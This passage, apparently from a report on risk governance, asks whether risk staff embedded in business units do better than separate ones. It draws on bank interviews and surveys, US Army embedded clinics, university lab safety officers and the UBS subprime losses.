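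Power and colleagues describe two ways in which risk managers tried to gain authority without policing the business. "Partnership builders" joined the committees where the business made decisions and built trust through individual relationships. "Partnering overseers" tried to make business staff think more like risk managers, mainly through training. One bank planned a risk academy for employees outside the risk department, and its chief risk officer wanted everyone to feel like the chief risk officer. Most firms mixed the two approaches. An international insurer started with formal training, then gave the job to a manager who worked through existing projects, for example by joining the human resources department's discussions about pay.

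Both kinds of risk manager felt they had to earn access by being useful. One had a monthly two-hour meeting with senior executives but had cancelled the latest one because she had nothing important enough to say and didn't want to lose their attention. At an investment bank, the researchers heard that the chief risk officer had no automatic right to join the main decision-making committees and had to contribute something to get a seat.

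This probably makes risk managers better prepared, but it gives the business some control over whom it listens to. A trader can easily see the value of a risk manager who helps restructure a deal, but a risk manager who prevents a loss can rarely prove that it would have happened. If risk managers get access only by being useful, they have a reason to bring welcome advice and save their objections for later. A right to attend, like the access to business lines that the Basel Committee expects, protects them when the business would rather keep them out.

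Helping teams manage risk can also make it less clear who is responsible for it. Some firms appointed local "risk champions", employees without specialist training who helped their own teams manage risk. One chief risk officer said that the champions' colleagues often relaxed, since someone else would now deal with the matter. This resembles the moral licensing that Pernell and colleagues proposed to explain why banks with chief risk officers bought more derivatives. Another interviewee thought that risk directors might get little of the reward when things went well and take the blame when they didn't.

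### Where contact helped

The clearest benefit of contact was early warning. A manager responsible for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, systems or people, said that departments were more likely to report losses and near misses when they talked to risk staff often. The difference was greatest for events that had cost no money. This is plausible because a payment sent to the wrong account and recovered an hour later leaves no recorded loss, so risk staff will usually learn about it only if someone tells them.

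Her team was about to move into the first line, and a separate group-level function would take over formal oversight. She welcomed the move because it would let her question decisions as the business made them. She therefore had a personal reason to believe that contact was valuable, and she gave no figures. Well-run departments may also be better at both talking to risk staff and reporting mistakes.

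In two of the internal surveys, business staff rated how often they dealt with risk staff, from 1 (never) to 7 (daily). These ratings give a rough measure of how closeness affects contact.

| Insurer | Contact with the local risk team | Contact with the group risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist commercial insurer, mainly in the Lloyd's of London market | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| UK life insurer | 3.3 | 1.9 |

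Business staff at both insurers dealt with their local risk team more often than with the central one. At the Lloyd's insurer, some risk staff sat near the people who decided which risks to insure. A participant in the follow-up discussion said that when the company grew, much of the change in contact happened "overnight when we moved buildings". Where risk staff sit therefore seems to affect how often people speak to them, although the surveys were small and local teams also have more business in common with their neighbours.

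Counting conversations can be misleading, however. An underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, pointed out that it matters who starts the conversation. Asking a risk manager for advice is very different from having the auditors turn up. A bank that wanted to measure the benefit of embedding could count how often traders consult risk staff before they commit to a trade. None of the firms in the study was trying to measure contact, though one senior risk manager thought formal committees made up only 20% of risk management, and conversations and informal contact the rest.

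### Where contact hurt

A senior manager at the retail bank worried that close relations would lead risk staff to adopt the business's view. In the interviews that Power and colleagues recount, people mostly described such capture as a danger to guard against or as something that had happened at other firms. This doesn't show that capture was rare, because a risk manager who had sincerely adopted the business's view would not describe himself as captured, and a colleague who had noticed might not tell visiting researchers.

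Managers at the life insurer complained that too many people took part in each decision, even minor ones, because in the past nobody had wanted to be responsible for a choice that others hadn't approved. One participant suggested that convening a group could be a good way to avoid deciding anything. But business and risk staff had much less contact at this insurer than at the Lloyd's insurer, so its delays are a stronger argument against requiring many approvals than against placing risk staff in business units.

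Too much distance could also make disagreements worse. An adviser to an Australian-based bank described a central risk department that could block new products. Nobody could estimate a new product's risks precisely, and risk staff were more pessimistic than the people who wanted to sell it. If risk staff challenged too aggressively, they alienated the business, which would then probably tell them less about the next product.

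### An airline that worried less about capture

The airline's example suggests that risk staff may not need to sit close to a team to know what it is doing. The airline recorded even small safety events in a computer system, which flagged some of them for investigation. Investigators mainly used the system to question front-line staff and follow up on their own recommendations, and rarely met those staff in person. Several members of the safety department had been pilots, and some still flew. They therefore had insider knowledge and recent information without daily contact.

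When the airline wanted to observe a pilot during a flight, it still sent a fellow pilot instead of an investigator, because pilots revealed more to a colleague they trusted. A bank could likewise record routine trading data automatically and ask former traders to look into what the data don't explain.

The airline's safety staff said they were not worried about capture because they and the rest of the business wanted the same thing. That is truer of pilots, who are on the plane, than of traders, who can collect a bonus before a loss appears. But it is not entirely true of airlines either. Power and colleagues cite James Reason's research on industrial accidents, which describes supervisors deciding almost every day whether to cut corners on safety to meet a deadline.

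### How a shared language can narrow the questions

Power and colleagues conclude that risk managers need to understand the different languages of the business. One firm avoided the word "risk" altogether and discussed the same problems in terms of performance. This can get traders to listen to a risk manager they would otherwise ignore, but it can also make some questions harder to ask.

An underwriter at the Lloyd's insurer gave himself a low score for risk-taking because he considered his decisions calculated and well judged. To him, risk-taking meant taking a chance without calculating. A risk manager who used the term the same way could still ask whether he had done the calculation, but she might forget to ask whether it rested on a bad assumption. Experienced people often lose large amounts of money because of such assumptions.

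Risk managers at a large bank described how they would reconsider a limit on buy-to-let mortgages, which are loans to landlords. Fewer people could afford deposits, so more were renting and landlords wanted more loans. One of the managers said it was right to discuss raising the limit in those circumstances, provided the bank set criteria and kept its overall risk within bounds. Power and colleagues present this as a sensible, flexible attitude to limits, and it may well have been. But higher demand for loans doesn't show that borrowers will repay them. A risk manager who had adopted the business unit's outlook could have said the same thing, so we can't tell from the interview alone whether this was sound judgment without also tracking how the loans performed.

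### How a separate function loses touch

A separate risk department depends on reports from people who may see little point in writing them. At one insurer, business staff thought the risk department's requests for information were excessive and had no value. Power and colleagues also warn that staff may report less if a central department reacts badly to what they send. The department would then unknowingly be using old figures.

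A department with little knowledge of the business can still check whether people follow rules, and this checking may become most of its work. Managers at the life insurer admitted that they "gold-plated" their controls, adding more than anyone required. One said that most messages on the company's internal website were about procedures and that the company had for a time lost sight of its customers. Staff tended to blame regulators for such habits, but in the survey they reported more pressure from the company's own policies than from outside rules.

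Regulators contribute to the problem. Managers at the investment bank said that it had always relied on relationships and informal conversation, but was now adding paperwork because regulators found documents easier to assess and compare. The three researchers continued their fieldwork until 2015. According to the London School of Economics summary *Influencing risk culture change processes in financial institutions*, firms increasingly adopted formal toolkits and oversight structures that boards and regulators could inspect. Inspectors can read a committee's minutes, but there is usually no record of a useful conversation at a trading desk, so firms may neglect informal contact even if their risk managers value it.

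Separate risk staff still have an advantage that close contact with a business unit can't replace, because they can look at exposures across the whole bank. At one large bank that had avoided the worst losses of the crisis, specialists had managed each type of risk well but had not understood how exposures built up across types. The bank gave a central unit the job of understanding this buildup. An embedded risk manager who knew everything about his own desk might still have missed it.

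### Measuring risks or having a say in decisions

Risk departments also choose how far to involve themselves in the business. In *From counting risk to making risk count*, Mikes (2011) studied two banks in detail and carried out another 53 interviews with risk staff at five others between 2001 and 2010. She found two "calculative cultures", or attitudes to what numbers can do. Departments with "quantitative enthusiasm" concentrated on measuring risk. Those with "quantitative scepticism" gave senior managers scenarios, along with expert opinions about emerging risks.

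Risk managers who favoured measurement and those who were sceptical of it could both think of themselves as partners of the business. In *Chief risk officers at crunch time* (Mikes, 2008), some risk functions wanted an influential voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures formally into how the bank judged performance. A working-paper version, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, adds that sceptical chief risk officers drew on veteran experts' judgement for a wide range of decisions.

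Risk measures that affect performance ratings can influence every trade, even if the trader never meets a risk manager. But they cover only what somebody has put into the model. If the model assumes that any bond position can be sold within a week, a trader's rating won't suffer when her position takes three weeks to sell. A veteran risk manager may remember such delays, but that helps only if somebody asks him or he attends the meeting. His judgement is also harder to check than a model, and much of it may be lost when he retires.

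Mikes also found that risk experts sometimes tried to extend their authority and responsibility and sometimes to limit them. Some risk functions may therefore stay out of decisions by choice. A department that only supplies figures can avoid sharing the blame for what others do with them, and its figures may seem more objective as a result. But such a department would do little good on the bond desk, where someone needs to question a particular trade before it happens. Moving it onto the trading floor wouldn't help much unless its staff also saw questioning trades as their job.

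### Gaining influence through tools

In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. They examined how the managers built personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools ("toolmaking"). Earlier accounting research had explained experts' influence mainly by their formal position and personal ties. Hall and colleagues argue that tools can also be a source of influence.

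Power and colleagues summarise related work by the same three researchers, which distinguishes four types of risk expert. Compliance champions gain importance from regulation. Business partners win attention through constant personal involvement, technical champions make complicated tools easy to understand, and engaged toolmakers build new tools that contain their own expertise.

The bond desk's risk manager could turn his record of how long each large position took to sell into such a tool. If the trader starts consulting it before she proposes trades, he has influenced her without refusing any. A central risk department could also compare records from several desks.

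Traders might accept a tool because it is accurate or because they like its results. If a trader persuades the risk manager to leave out sales made in "unusual" market conditions, the record will look reassuring just when the bank most needs a warning. Wide use of a tool is therefore evidence of influence, but not of lower losses. In Pernell and colleagues' account, chief risk officers were influential partly because they helped banks take more risk.

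*Stepping into the unknown* describes a company that combined embedded and independent risk managers in a three-part risk function. The article presents risk management as a way for a company to learn by continually questioning its controls, strategies and scenarios. The company is an example of how the two roles can coexist, but a single case can't establish that combining them works better than using either alone.

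### What staff reported in different business units

Surveys can reach many more people than interviews and include the people risk staff are supposed to influence. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, collected 10,730 responses from three large banks, two in Australia and one in North America. The banks helped select the sample, and between 21% and 41% of the people they invited replied. The replies were anonymous and went straight to the researchers.

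Sheedy and Griffin examined 113 business units. One of their measures was "avoidance", the perception that colleagues ignore, excuse or play down problems and breaches of policy. The share of staff with a favourable view on this measure ranged from 28% in the worst unit to 90% in the best, with a median of 65%. Even within one bank, it ranged from 33% to 89%. But in about 95% of cases, colleagues in the same unit gave ratings similar enough for the researchers to say that the unit had a common view of its culture.

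A risk manager embedded in a business unit joins that unit's culture, which may differ greatly from that of the bank as a whole. In a unit where everyone excuses breaches, the risk manager would be the only person who objected. The survey didn't follow anyone who moved between units, so it can't show how quickly a risk manager would adapt to a new unit's culture. But it suggests that a bank should be more careful about placing a lone risk manager in some units than in others, and that a low average rate of problems across the bank would not make every posting safe.

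The survey also tested whether conduct was better where staff found risk managers useful. Staff rated risk managers on matters such as whether they added value to the unit's performance. Those who gave higher ratings reported more good behaviour of their own, such as speaking up. But after the researchers allowed for the quality of training, policies and pay, the ratings had almost no link with the bad behaviour staff had seen in colleagues, such as manipulating controls. The link disappeared when they also allowed for culture. People who like their risk managers may simply describe themselves more favourably. Good risk managers might still help indirectly by improving the unit's culture, an effect this method could hide.

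In all three banks, risk and audit staff saw slightly more avoidance than other employees did. Sheedy and Griffin think these staff are more alert to problems. This could be a sign of healthy detachment, but the survey combined risk staff with auditors and did not compare embedded risk managers with separate ones, so it did not directly test whether embedded staff come to see fewer problems.

In *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior*, Sheedy and Griffin (2018) extended the research to seven Australian and Canadian banks. Employees generally thought their bank's arrangements for managing risk were effective, except for pay. Culture again varied between business units. The researchers caution that they measured everything at the same time, so they can't prove that better culture or risk arrangements caused better behaviour.

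Sheedy and Griffin also worry less than Power and colleagues about excessive control. Power and colleagues treat both too much control and too little as dangers. In their 2014 report, Sheedy and Griffin suspected that banks rarely give risk management too much priority except just after a crisis, because shareholders gain from risks that outsiders can't see. The gold-plating at the life insurer fits either view, since the researchers visited it only a few years after 2008. If Sheedy and Griffin are right, a risk function that seems obstructive in the years after a crisis may be about right a decade later, when fewer people remember why the bank created it.

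Senior staff in both surveys had a more favorable view of their bank's risk culture than junior staff did. Sheedy and Griffin attribute this to people hiding bad news from those above them. A separate risk department that talks mainly to heads of business units would therefore get an optimistic account even if those heads were honest. It would need its own contacts among junior staff, or an anonymous survey, to learn about the problems they see.

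## Field studies in army clinics and university laboratories

A risk manager who has come to side with the traders she oversees is unlikely to say so in an interview, but an observer who stays for months can see what she does when they push back. Two researchers did this kind of observation outside banking, one in US Army mental health clinics and the other in university laboratories. Both studied professionals who had to change the behaviour of people they couldn't command. At each site, some professionals had much more contact with those people than others did.

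### Clinicians and commanders in the US Army

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army began building a mental health clinic for every combat brigade. The U.S. Army (2013) described a clinic as a team of 13, including psychologists and social workers, within walking distance of the soldiers' place of duty. A fully staffed clinic had one clinician as the contact for each battalion, one of the units that make up a brigade. The Army called these clinics "embedded", but the clinicians worked among their own colleagues rather than inside the brigade.

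Commanders and clinicians had real reasons to disagree. According to a summary of the research published by NNED, a behavioural health network, commanders typically had to keep at least 90% of their sub-units ready to deploy, and the Army regularly assessed them on this. A clinician who excused a soldier from a field exercise made the target harder to meet. Clinicians also guarded medical information that commanders wanted. Clinicians stereotyped commanders as "bullies", and commanders stereotyped clinicians as "Berkeley hippies".

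*Warriors versus experts* (DiBenigno, 2016) is a 30-month study of this conflict. According to MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?*, DiBenigno spent more than 600 hours interviewing and observing people at 18 clinics on four Army posts. She then compared four clinics on one post in detail, each serving a different brigade. Clinicians at only two of these clinics looked after particular units. Yale Daily News reports that she also considered clinicians the Army had placed fully inside a brigade.

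| Where clinicians worked | Contact with commanders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In a clinic, with no particular units | Rarely personal | Commanders followed 18% of recommendations |
| In a clinic, each assigned to particular units | Regular, with the same few commanders | Commanders followed 90% of recommendations |
| Inside the brigade | Close and personal | Clinicians were at high risk of losing sight of their patients' recovery |

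In a brigade without assigned clinicians, a soldier who needed watching around the clock slept on a cot beside the unit's front desk, which was humiliating and made recovery harder. In a brigade with assigned clinicians, a soldier under the same observation slept at a sergeant's house. The clinician and commander discreetly arranged a less stressful role for another soldier, who then attended a training exercise under closer supervision.

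DiBenigno calls the successful arrangement "anchored personalization" in her journal article, *Anchored Personalization in Managing Goal Conflict between Professional Groups*. "Personalization" means that a clinician assigned to a team deals with its commander for long enough that they stop seeing each other as stereotypes. "Anchored" means that the clinician is based away from the team and spends the working day among other clinicians, who keep her attached to her profession's aims.

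The 18% and 90% figures are good evidence for assigning clinicians to units but weak evidence for the home base, since clinicians at all four clinics had one. The case for the home base depends on what DiBenigno saw happen to clinicians without it. Counting accepted recommendations wouldn't have helped make that case, because a clinician who had fully adopted a commander's outlook would recommend only what the commander already wanted, and her acceptance rate might be close to 100%.

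The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the 90%, because assigned clinicians may have learned which requests a commander would refuse and stopped making them. MIT Sloan reports that they remained effective advocates for their patients, and the soldier did get an easier role at the training exercise. But he still went, as his commander presumably wanted. The Army could check by asking clinicians who had never met the commanders what they would have recommended after reading the patients' files.

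Assigning clinicians to particular units also makes a clinic less efficient. According to Yale Daily News, clinicians who see only their own units' soldiers can't fill gaps in their schedules with other patients or cover for a colleague. In later research at more posts, DiBenigno found that assignment was not enough by itself. Clinicians with heavy caseloads and no time to talk to commanders largely failed to gain influence. She suggests that clinicians introduce themselves to commanders before the first dispute.

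### Safety officers at the laboratory bench

In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two groups of safety officers at an American research university she calls Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. She shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month over 22 months, and also conducted 61 formal interviews. The comparison covers the 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so the same scientists dealt with both groups.

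The health physicists and biosafety officers had similar qualifications and legal responsibilities, and a laboratory needed a licence for either radioactive or biological material. The two groups' daily work was very different. The health physicists collected radioactive waste, delivered supplies and tested floors and sinks for contamination, which took them into each laboratory two or three times a month. The biosafety officers left most such jobs to contractors and technicians. They read scientific journals, advised on licences, and visited mainly for an annual inspection and training session.

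Huising calls the menial jobs "scut work", a hospital term for tasks that someone less qualified could do. These jobs gave the health physicists a reason to be in the laboratories when nothing was wrong. One who had been at Eastern for 40 years said he worried about laboratories where people looked tense, because they might be about to publish and were more likely to make mistakes. He visited those laboratories more often. An embedded risk manager has similar soft information about a trader's bad month.

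The biosafety officers knew the science but were unfamiliar with daily laboratory work. When a graduate student asked one of them how to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem, the officer gave the wrong answer. A junior officer did see the value of waste collection, because contractors told him when they found biological waste outside a laboratory that had never produced any. He had discovered several new laboratories this way. A senior colleague saw no need for this, since the rules already required laboratories to register.

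Frequent visits also made it easier to correct people. One health physicist found a contaminated needle in an ordinary waste bag and told the researchers to remove the needles themselves. The physicist left them a proper container, listened to their complaints about the training, and had the whole laboratory retrained within a week. The biosafety officers usually issued formal reprimands for similar mistakes after the annual inspection. Researchers resented the reprimands, partly because the rules still confused them.

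### What the laboratory study measured

Eastern had tolerated both approaches for decades. After a federal environmental inspection in 1999, it set up a management system meant to move responsibility for safety from the specialists to the academic departments. The system let researchers take complaints to managers who wanted to change how the specialists worked.

Researchers made seven complaints about the health physicists' practices during the study, and none went beyond the laboratory. They made 13 about the biosafety officers, who settled only two themselves. Managers responded to the other 11 by making the biosafety officers write down their procedures and moving much of their oversight to the departments. They also asked the health physicists to take over the disposal of biological needles and broken glass.

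Huising saw researchers try to follow the health physicists' instructions, but she did not measure whether their laboratories were safer. Before the management system, recorded accidents and failures had not differed between the two approaches. But these records are a poor test of safety, because the health physicists kept many problems out of them. One described fixing whatever he found so that there was "no record" and nobody outside the laboratory knew.

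This discretion probably made researchers more willing to admit mistakes, but it could also hide a pattern. If five laboratories misuse the same type of waste bag after the same training session, the training needs to change, but no one in charge will learn that if each mistake is corrected privately. The health physicists partly avoided this problem by talking to one another about each laboratory. A bank that relied on such conversations would lose the information when people left.

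A complaint that reaches managers may also do some good. Health physicists and biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers strongly disliked the rule. One argued that opening doors with chemicals in her hands made a spill more likely. The health physicists sympathised, joked and kept coming back until people made some effort to comply. Complaints about the biosafety officers' rule reached managers, who asked which regulation required it. No regulation did, so the university dropped the rule.

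Huising treats the health physicists' success with the door rule as a sign of authority, but whether that success was useful depends on whether the rule prevented infections. If it did, the biosafety officers' distance led the university to lose a useful protection. If the rule was unnecessary, the health physicists' charm helped to preserve a bad rule, and the complaints about the biosafety officers led to the removal of one. Telling which is true would require evidence on spills and infections.

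The health physicists also did favours that had little to do with radiation, such as changing dirty exhaust filters. They lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor, who later gave one of them valuable information about his own and other departments. A health physicist who offered to handle a laboratory move himself was told he was "the only one who ever sticks up for us". The same remark from a trader to a bank's risk manager would be slightly alarming, because it could mean the risk manager had grown too close to the trader. Huising saw favours produce information and cooperation, but she did not test whether the friendliest laboratories got away with more violations.

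### Fitting written rules to laboratory work

Safety staff need some freedom to adapt because no rule can cover every bench and experiment. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) draw on six years of observing the creation of a safety management system. They found that front-line managers tried to keep daily work within an acceptable range, close to what the regulations specified, but did not expect exact obedience.

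Huising and Silbey describe how the managers talked openly about where work departed from the rules, asked open-ended questions about why, combined different people's accounts, and arranged practical compromises. With the laboratory doors, for example, they might ask when people prop them open and then move a freezer or fit automatic closers. Huising and Silbey conclude that compliance depended more on understanding how people relied on one another than on the management system itself.

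Compromising with a unit does not have to mean excusing it from the rules, though it easily can. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) compares a biology and a chemistry department with similar risks and amounts of hazardous waste. Safety administrators adapted to each department's habits, and both eventually complied. Chemists came to see safety as part of science, while biologists saw it as part of the setting where they did science. A risk manager might likewise hold two trading desks to the same limit but explain it differently to each.

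Some staff may need to keep applying rules strictly. In MIT News' *Anthropologist Silbey receives award for research on forging safety in science labs*, Silbey cites research by Rodrigo Canales on small loans in Mexico. Repayment was best in branches where some loan officers followed the spirit of the rules and others insisted on the letter. This fits the idea of letting embedded staff compromise while a colleague elsewhere checks the result.

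Skilful persuasion also has limits if people can ignore it without consequences. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, show that universities shield professors from the consequences of what happens in their laboratories. A risk manager would face the same difficulty with a star trader whose bonus never falls after a breach.

### Did the arrangements cause the results?

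The health physicists began work at Eastern in 1949 and the biosafety officers in 1977. Each group's founders chose its approach largely by preference, and hostility from the laboratories was not the reason for keeping their distance. This strengthens the comparison, as does studying both groups in the same 71 laboratories, which removes differences between scientists.

But there was only one group of each kind, so a study of 700 laboratories at Eastern would have had almost the same weakness. The biosafety officers dealt with materials that can multiply and whose dangers are sometimes unknown. They also covered well over 200 laboratories, while the health physicists covered well over 100. The biosafety officers may have had harder rules to explain, or been less tactful in explaining them.

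DiBenigno's detailed comparison covers two successful and two unsuccessful brigades, all on one post. The Army had no single method of staffing the clinics, so a well-organised clinic director might both assign clinicians to units and be better at handling commanders. She saw the same process at the other posts, which supports her findings. But she was not a complete outsider, because her MIT team had recommended the clinics and she helped write guidance for running them, Srinivasan and DiBenigno's *Developing the Embedded Behavioral Health Checklists*. The gap between 18% and 90% is too large to dismiss, but clinics elsewhere might see a much smaller one.

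### Would the same methods work on a trading desk?

Army commanders and clinicians clashed sharply because one soldier's treatment could lower a commander's readiness score, but many of their disputes had a solution that suited both sides. A clinician told the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Voices* that the clinics increased the number of soldiers able to deploy by identifying earlier in the deployment cycle those who couldn't. If that is right, commanders benefited from the work of clinicians who seemed to be obstructing them.

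Safety officers and scientists were even less at odds. The rules took up the scientists' time, but a radioactive spill could harm them too. A bond trader, however, may gain from a risk whose cost falls mainly on the bank. She and the risk manager can sometimes redesign the trade together, as JP Morgan Private Bank's staff did, but sometimes the risk manager should refuse it. Neither study followed professionals who regularly had to refuse their hosts something worth a lot of money. The laboratory results may apply better to research teams, including those in AI companies, than to trading desks.

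A bank could still apply both studies by assigning one risk manager to the bond desk long enough to get to know the traders, while having him work most of the week among other risk managers. These colleagues would remind him of his profession, as the identity experiments did with their participants, and could also question his decisions every day. The evidence for building a personal relationship with the traders is stronger than the evidence for working among other risk managers.

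He would also need a regular job that takes him to the desk when nobody is asking for a favour. For example, he could go through the unsold bonds with the traders each morning to update his record of how long large positions take to sell. A junior employee could do this dull work, but the same was true of collecting waste from the laboratories. Unlike the health physicists, he should write down the small problems he settles, so that the risk department can see whether other desks have them too.

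It matters which jobs risk staff help with. The health physicists moved a professor's refrigerators without having to defend his experiments, but helping a trader structure a deal puts a reviewer's judgement at greater risk, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest. The bank should also let a second risk manager get to know the desk, because assigned staff in the army clinics couldn't easily cover for one another.

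## Inquiries into losses at UBS, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse

After a bank loses billions, investigators can read emails and committee minutes that outside researchers rarely see. Inquiries at four banks examined the staff who should have stopped the losses. At UBS, the risk staff were formally separate from the traders but shared their mistaken beliefs. At JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse, some of the risk staff worked inside the business that caused the harm, though each bank also had other problems serious enough to explain much of that harm.

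### The super senior positions at UBS

UBS, a large Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by American home loans. In *Subprime Crisis*, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), which then supervised Swiss banks, traced roughly half of this, $21.7 billion, to positions that UBS had considered virtually free of risk.

The positions came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank buys slices of many mortgage bundles, pools them and cuts the pool into new slices. In both the bundles and the pool, the lowest slice takes the first losses when borrowers stop paying, then the ones above it in turn. Bankers call the top slice of the pool "super senior". It loses nothing until every slice below it has gone, so the rating agencies graded it AAA, the safest grade.

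The cushion below the super senior slice could disappear very quickly. In an invented example, a CDO owns the slices that absorb losses between 5% and 8% of each mortgage bundle, and the super senior slice is the top 60% of the CDO. If every bundle loses the same percentage, the losses are as follows.

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the slices the CDO owns | Loss on the super senior slice |
|---|---|---|
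| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 33% | 0% |
| 7% | 67% | 44% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

If mortgage losses rise from 6% to 8%, the super senior slice goes from having no losses to being worthless. The cushion beneath it would work much better if the bundles did not all do badly together, but a national fall in house prices hurts them all at once. The Commission found that UBS had not allowed for this difference between a AAA-rated CDO and a AAA-rated company or government.

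Super senior slices paid little interest, so few outside investors wanted them. UBS's CDO desk kept them because banks could not have gone on creating CDOs unless somebody did. UBS funded all its businesses on the same cheap terms, however they used the money, so the desk could earn a small margin on each position. It needed a huge volume to make this worthwhile, and by the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion. According to The Economist's *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong* (2008), the desk had at most 40 staff and was responsible for about $12 billion of write-downs in 2007 alone.

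The desk did buy protection, some of it from specialist insurers whose own finances would weaken if the CDOs they insured lost value. Other hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion position. UBS still treated these positions as fully hedged and left them out of its risk reports, so senior managers couldn't see how much the bank owned. The chairman and chief executive first received a full picture on 6 August 2007, when it was too late to do much.

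### Control staff who relied on the business

UBS had the separate functions that supervisors ask for. Market risk and credit risk teams oversaw the trading, a finance unit checked valuations, and internal audit reviewed the investment bank. The Commission did not discuss where these staff sat, and it mentioned no risk managers on the CDO desk. The case therefore mostly tests whether a separate risk function can avoid depending on the traders' view.

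UBS's market risk team relied mainly on value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. Staff used the AAA rating of a super senior position to choose which past prices to study. Those prices covered five fairly calm years, so even an unhedged position seemed to add very little risk. Banks use stress tests to catch risks that value at risk misses, but UBS had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

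The market risk team also took its data from the traders' own systems. UBS told its shareholders in April 2008 that these systems did not record borrowers' credit scores, the year of the mortgages or whether the lender had first claim on the house. They also didn't distinguish a CDO from a simpler security. The team generally did not examine the mortgages underneath a CDO, and the desk apparently didn't either. Putting a risk manager on the desk would not have solved this problem by itself, because he couldn't have learned about the mortgages from traders who hadn't examined them.

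Control staff also accepted the traders' view of how easily UBS could sell its securities. One unit invested the bank's spare cash in AAA securities backed by assorted loans and assumed that it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. The Commission found that control staff shared this assumption, which led to write-downs of $1.99 billion. The CDO desk was also convinced that it could sell or hedge its $50 billion of super senior positions at short notice.

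The UBS traders made the same kind of assumption as the bond trader who promised to sell within a week, but on a far larger scale. A record of how long past sales took would help on her desk, but it might have misled UBS. Sales in calm years would have made their assumption look reasonable, and nobody had ever tried to sell $50 billion of super senior CDOs in a panic.

Before the crisis, UBS's controls could stop risks that the bank recognised. UBS repeatedly refused its investment bankers higher limits and turned down loans to heavily indebted companies. It had lost a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, so it strongly preferred securities to loans that it might not be able to sell. What it learned from those losses was part of the reason it failed to recognise the risk that hurt it in the crisis.

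### Approval after UBS already held the positions

To create a CDO, the desk first bought the underlying assets and held them on the bank's books, in what bankers call a warehouse. Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) quotes UBS's admission to shareholders that it had no overall limit on the warehouse in 2006 or 2007. Control staff approved CDOs one at a time, fairly late in the process.

The approval of hedges was worse, because UBS began the process for its cheaper hedges only after it had acquired the super senior positions they were supposed to protect. The Commission thought that approval of the positions themselves may have become "a kind of 'fait accompli'". A risk manager who refused the hedge would have left the bank with the same position and less protection, so he had little reason to refuse. He would have had real power only if the desk had needed approval to keep the position.

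UBS also had a process for approving new lines of business. A review under that process would have covered the whole activity and might have led to a ceiling on its size. Staff were preparing one in mid-2007 when the market collapsed. On the bond desk, the equivalent mistake would be to approve twenty separate requests for $5 million without deciding whether the desk should hold another $100 million.

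Control staff worked under daily pressure for quick decisions that suited the business. Traders found the checks tedious and were frustrated by refusals and delays. The Commission saw a tendency to carry out the checks "as speedily and sparingly as possible", and thought this might have made them less effective. Lanka Business Online reported that UBS blamed its market risk team for not sufficiently "challenging" the CDO desk as subprime holdings grew. A separate reporting line doesn't remove this pressure, because traders can still repeatedly call staff in another department.

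### No evidence of deliberate blindness

The Commission found no evidence that control staff had recognised the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses. The traders trusted the bank's risk controls, which relied on the same AAA ratings as the trades. In the second quarter of 2007, the desk kept more super senior positions and its managers considered asking for higher limits to hold still more, whereas people who expected a disaster would probably have started selling.

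In a study prepared for UBS, the historian Tobias Straumann also blamed complacency rather than gambling, according to WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report*. In 2010 the bank conceded that its risk control had relied too heavily on statistical models and that it had rarely questioned outside ratings, Swissinfo reported.

If these accounts are right, better pay or a more independent boss for the risk staff would not have been enough. But that doesn't mean the risk staff had adopted the traders' views by working with them. Their faith in AAA ratings could have come from the rating agencies instead. The Commission noted that nearly every other large player made the same mistake, as did the supervisors. The UBS case shows that risk staff and traders can overlook the same risk, but it offers little evidence that working closely together was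 the cause.

UBS still lost far more than most of its competitors. Cheap internal funding and the lack of hard limits on the balance sheet explain the difference better than the shared mistake does. The board had also set ambitious growth targets for the investment bank, and Swissinfo reported that UBS based bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering whether it would last. A new internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, took more than 100 senior people from the investment bank, according to Fortune. Closing the fund in 2007 occupied managers during the months when they might still have reduced the bank's exposure.

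### Warnings from people who were not on the desk

A fixed-income research group at UBS, functionally separate from daily trading, wrote three periodicals about mortgage securities and CDOs. It also gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". From early 2007 the group questioned whether models could value subprime securities at all. Its publications contained plenty of evidence that the market was getting worse, but the bank failed to act on it.

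According to the Commission, the UBS analysts who warned about subprime had not expected AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them. A risk manager who read every issue they published might have worried about the lower slices of a CDO and still approved the super senior ones. Press accounts are less careful and make it sound as if greedy traders ignored a clear warning. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade press, says that the analysts were warning about subprime while the CDO and mortgage teams asked for higher limits.

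Other people at UBS also raised concerns, as the Commission and The Economist describe.

| Who | What they raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in fixed income | The worsening subprime market and doubts about valuation models | The bank did not respond |
| Internal auditors | How suddenly a AAA-rated CDO could lose value | A group risk committee ordered a detailed review, which finished after the crisis had begun |
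| Internal auditors | Weak systems and approval processes in the investment bank | The bank was slow to fix its systems |
| The treasury department | A cap on the investment bank's illiquid assets, early in 2007 | Nothing |
| Top executives | The weakening US housing market, in September 2006 | Investment bankers assured them that all was well |

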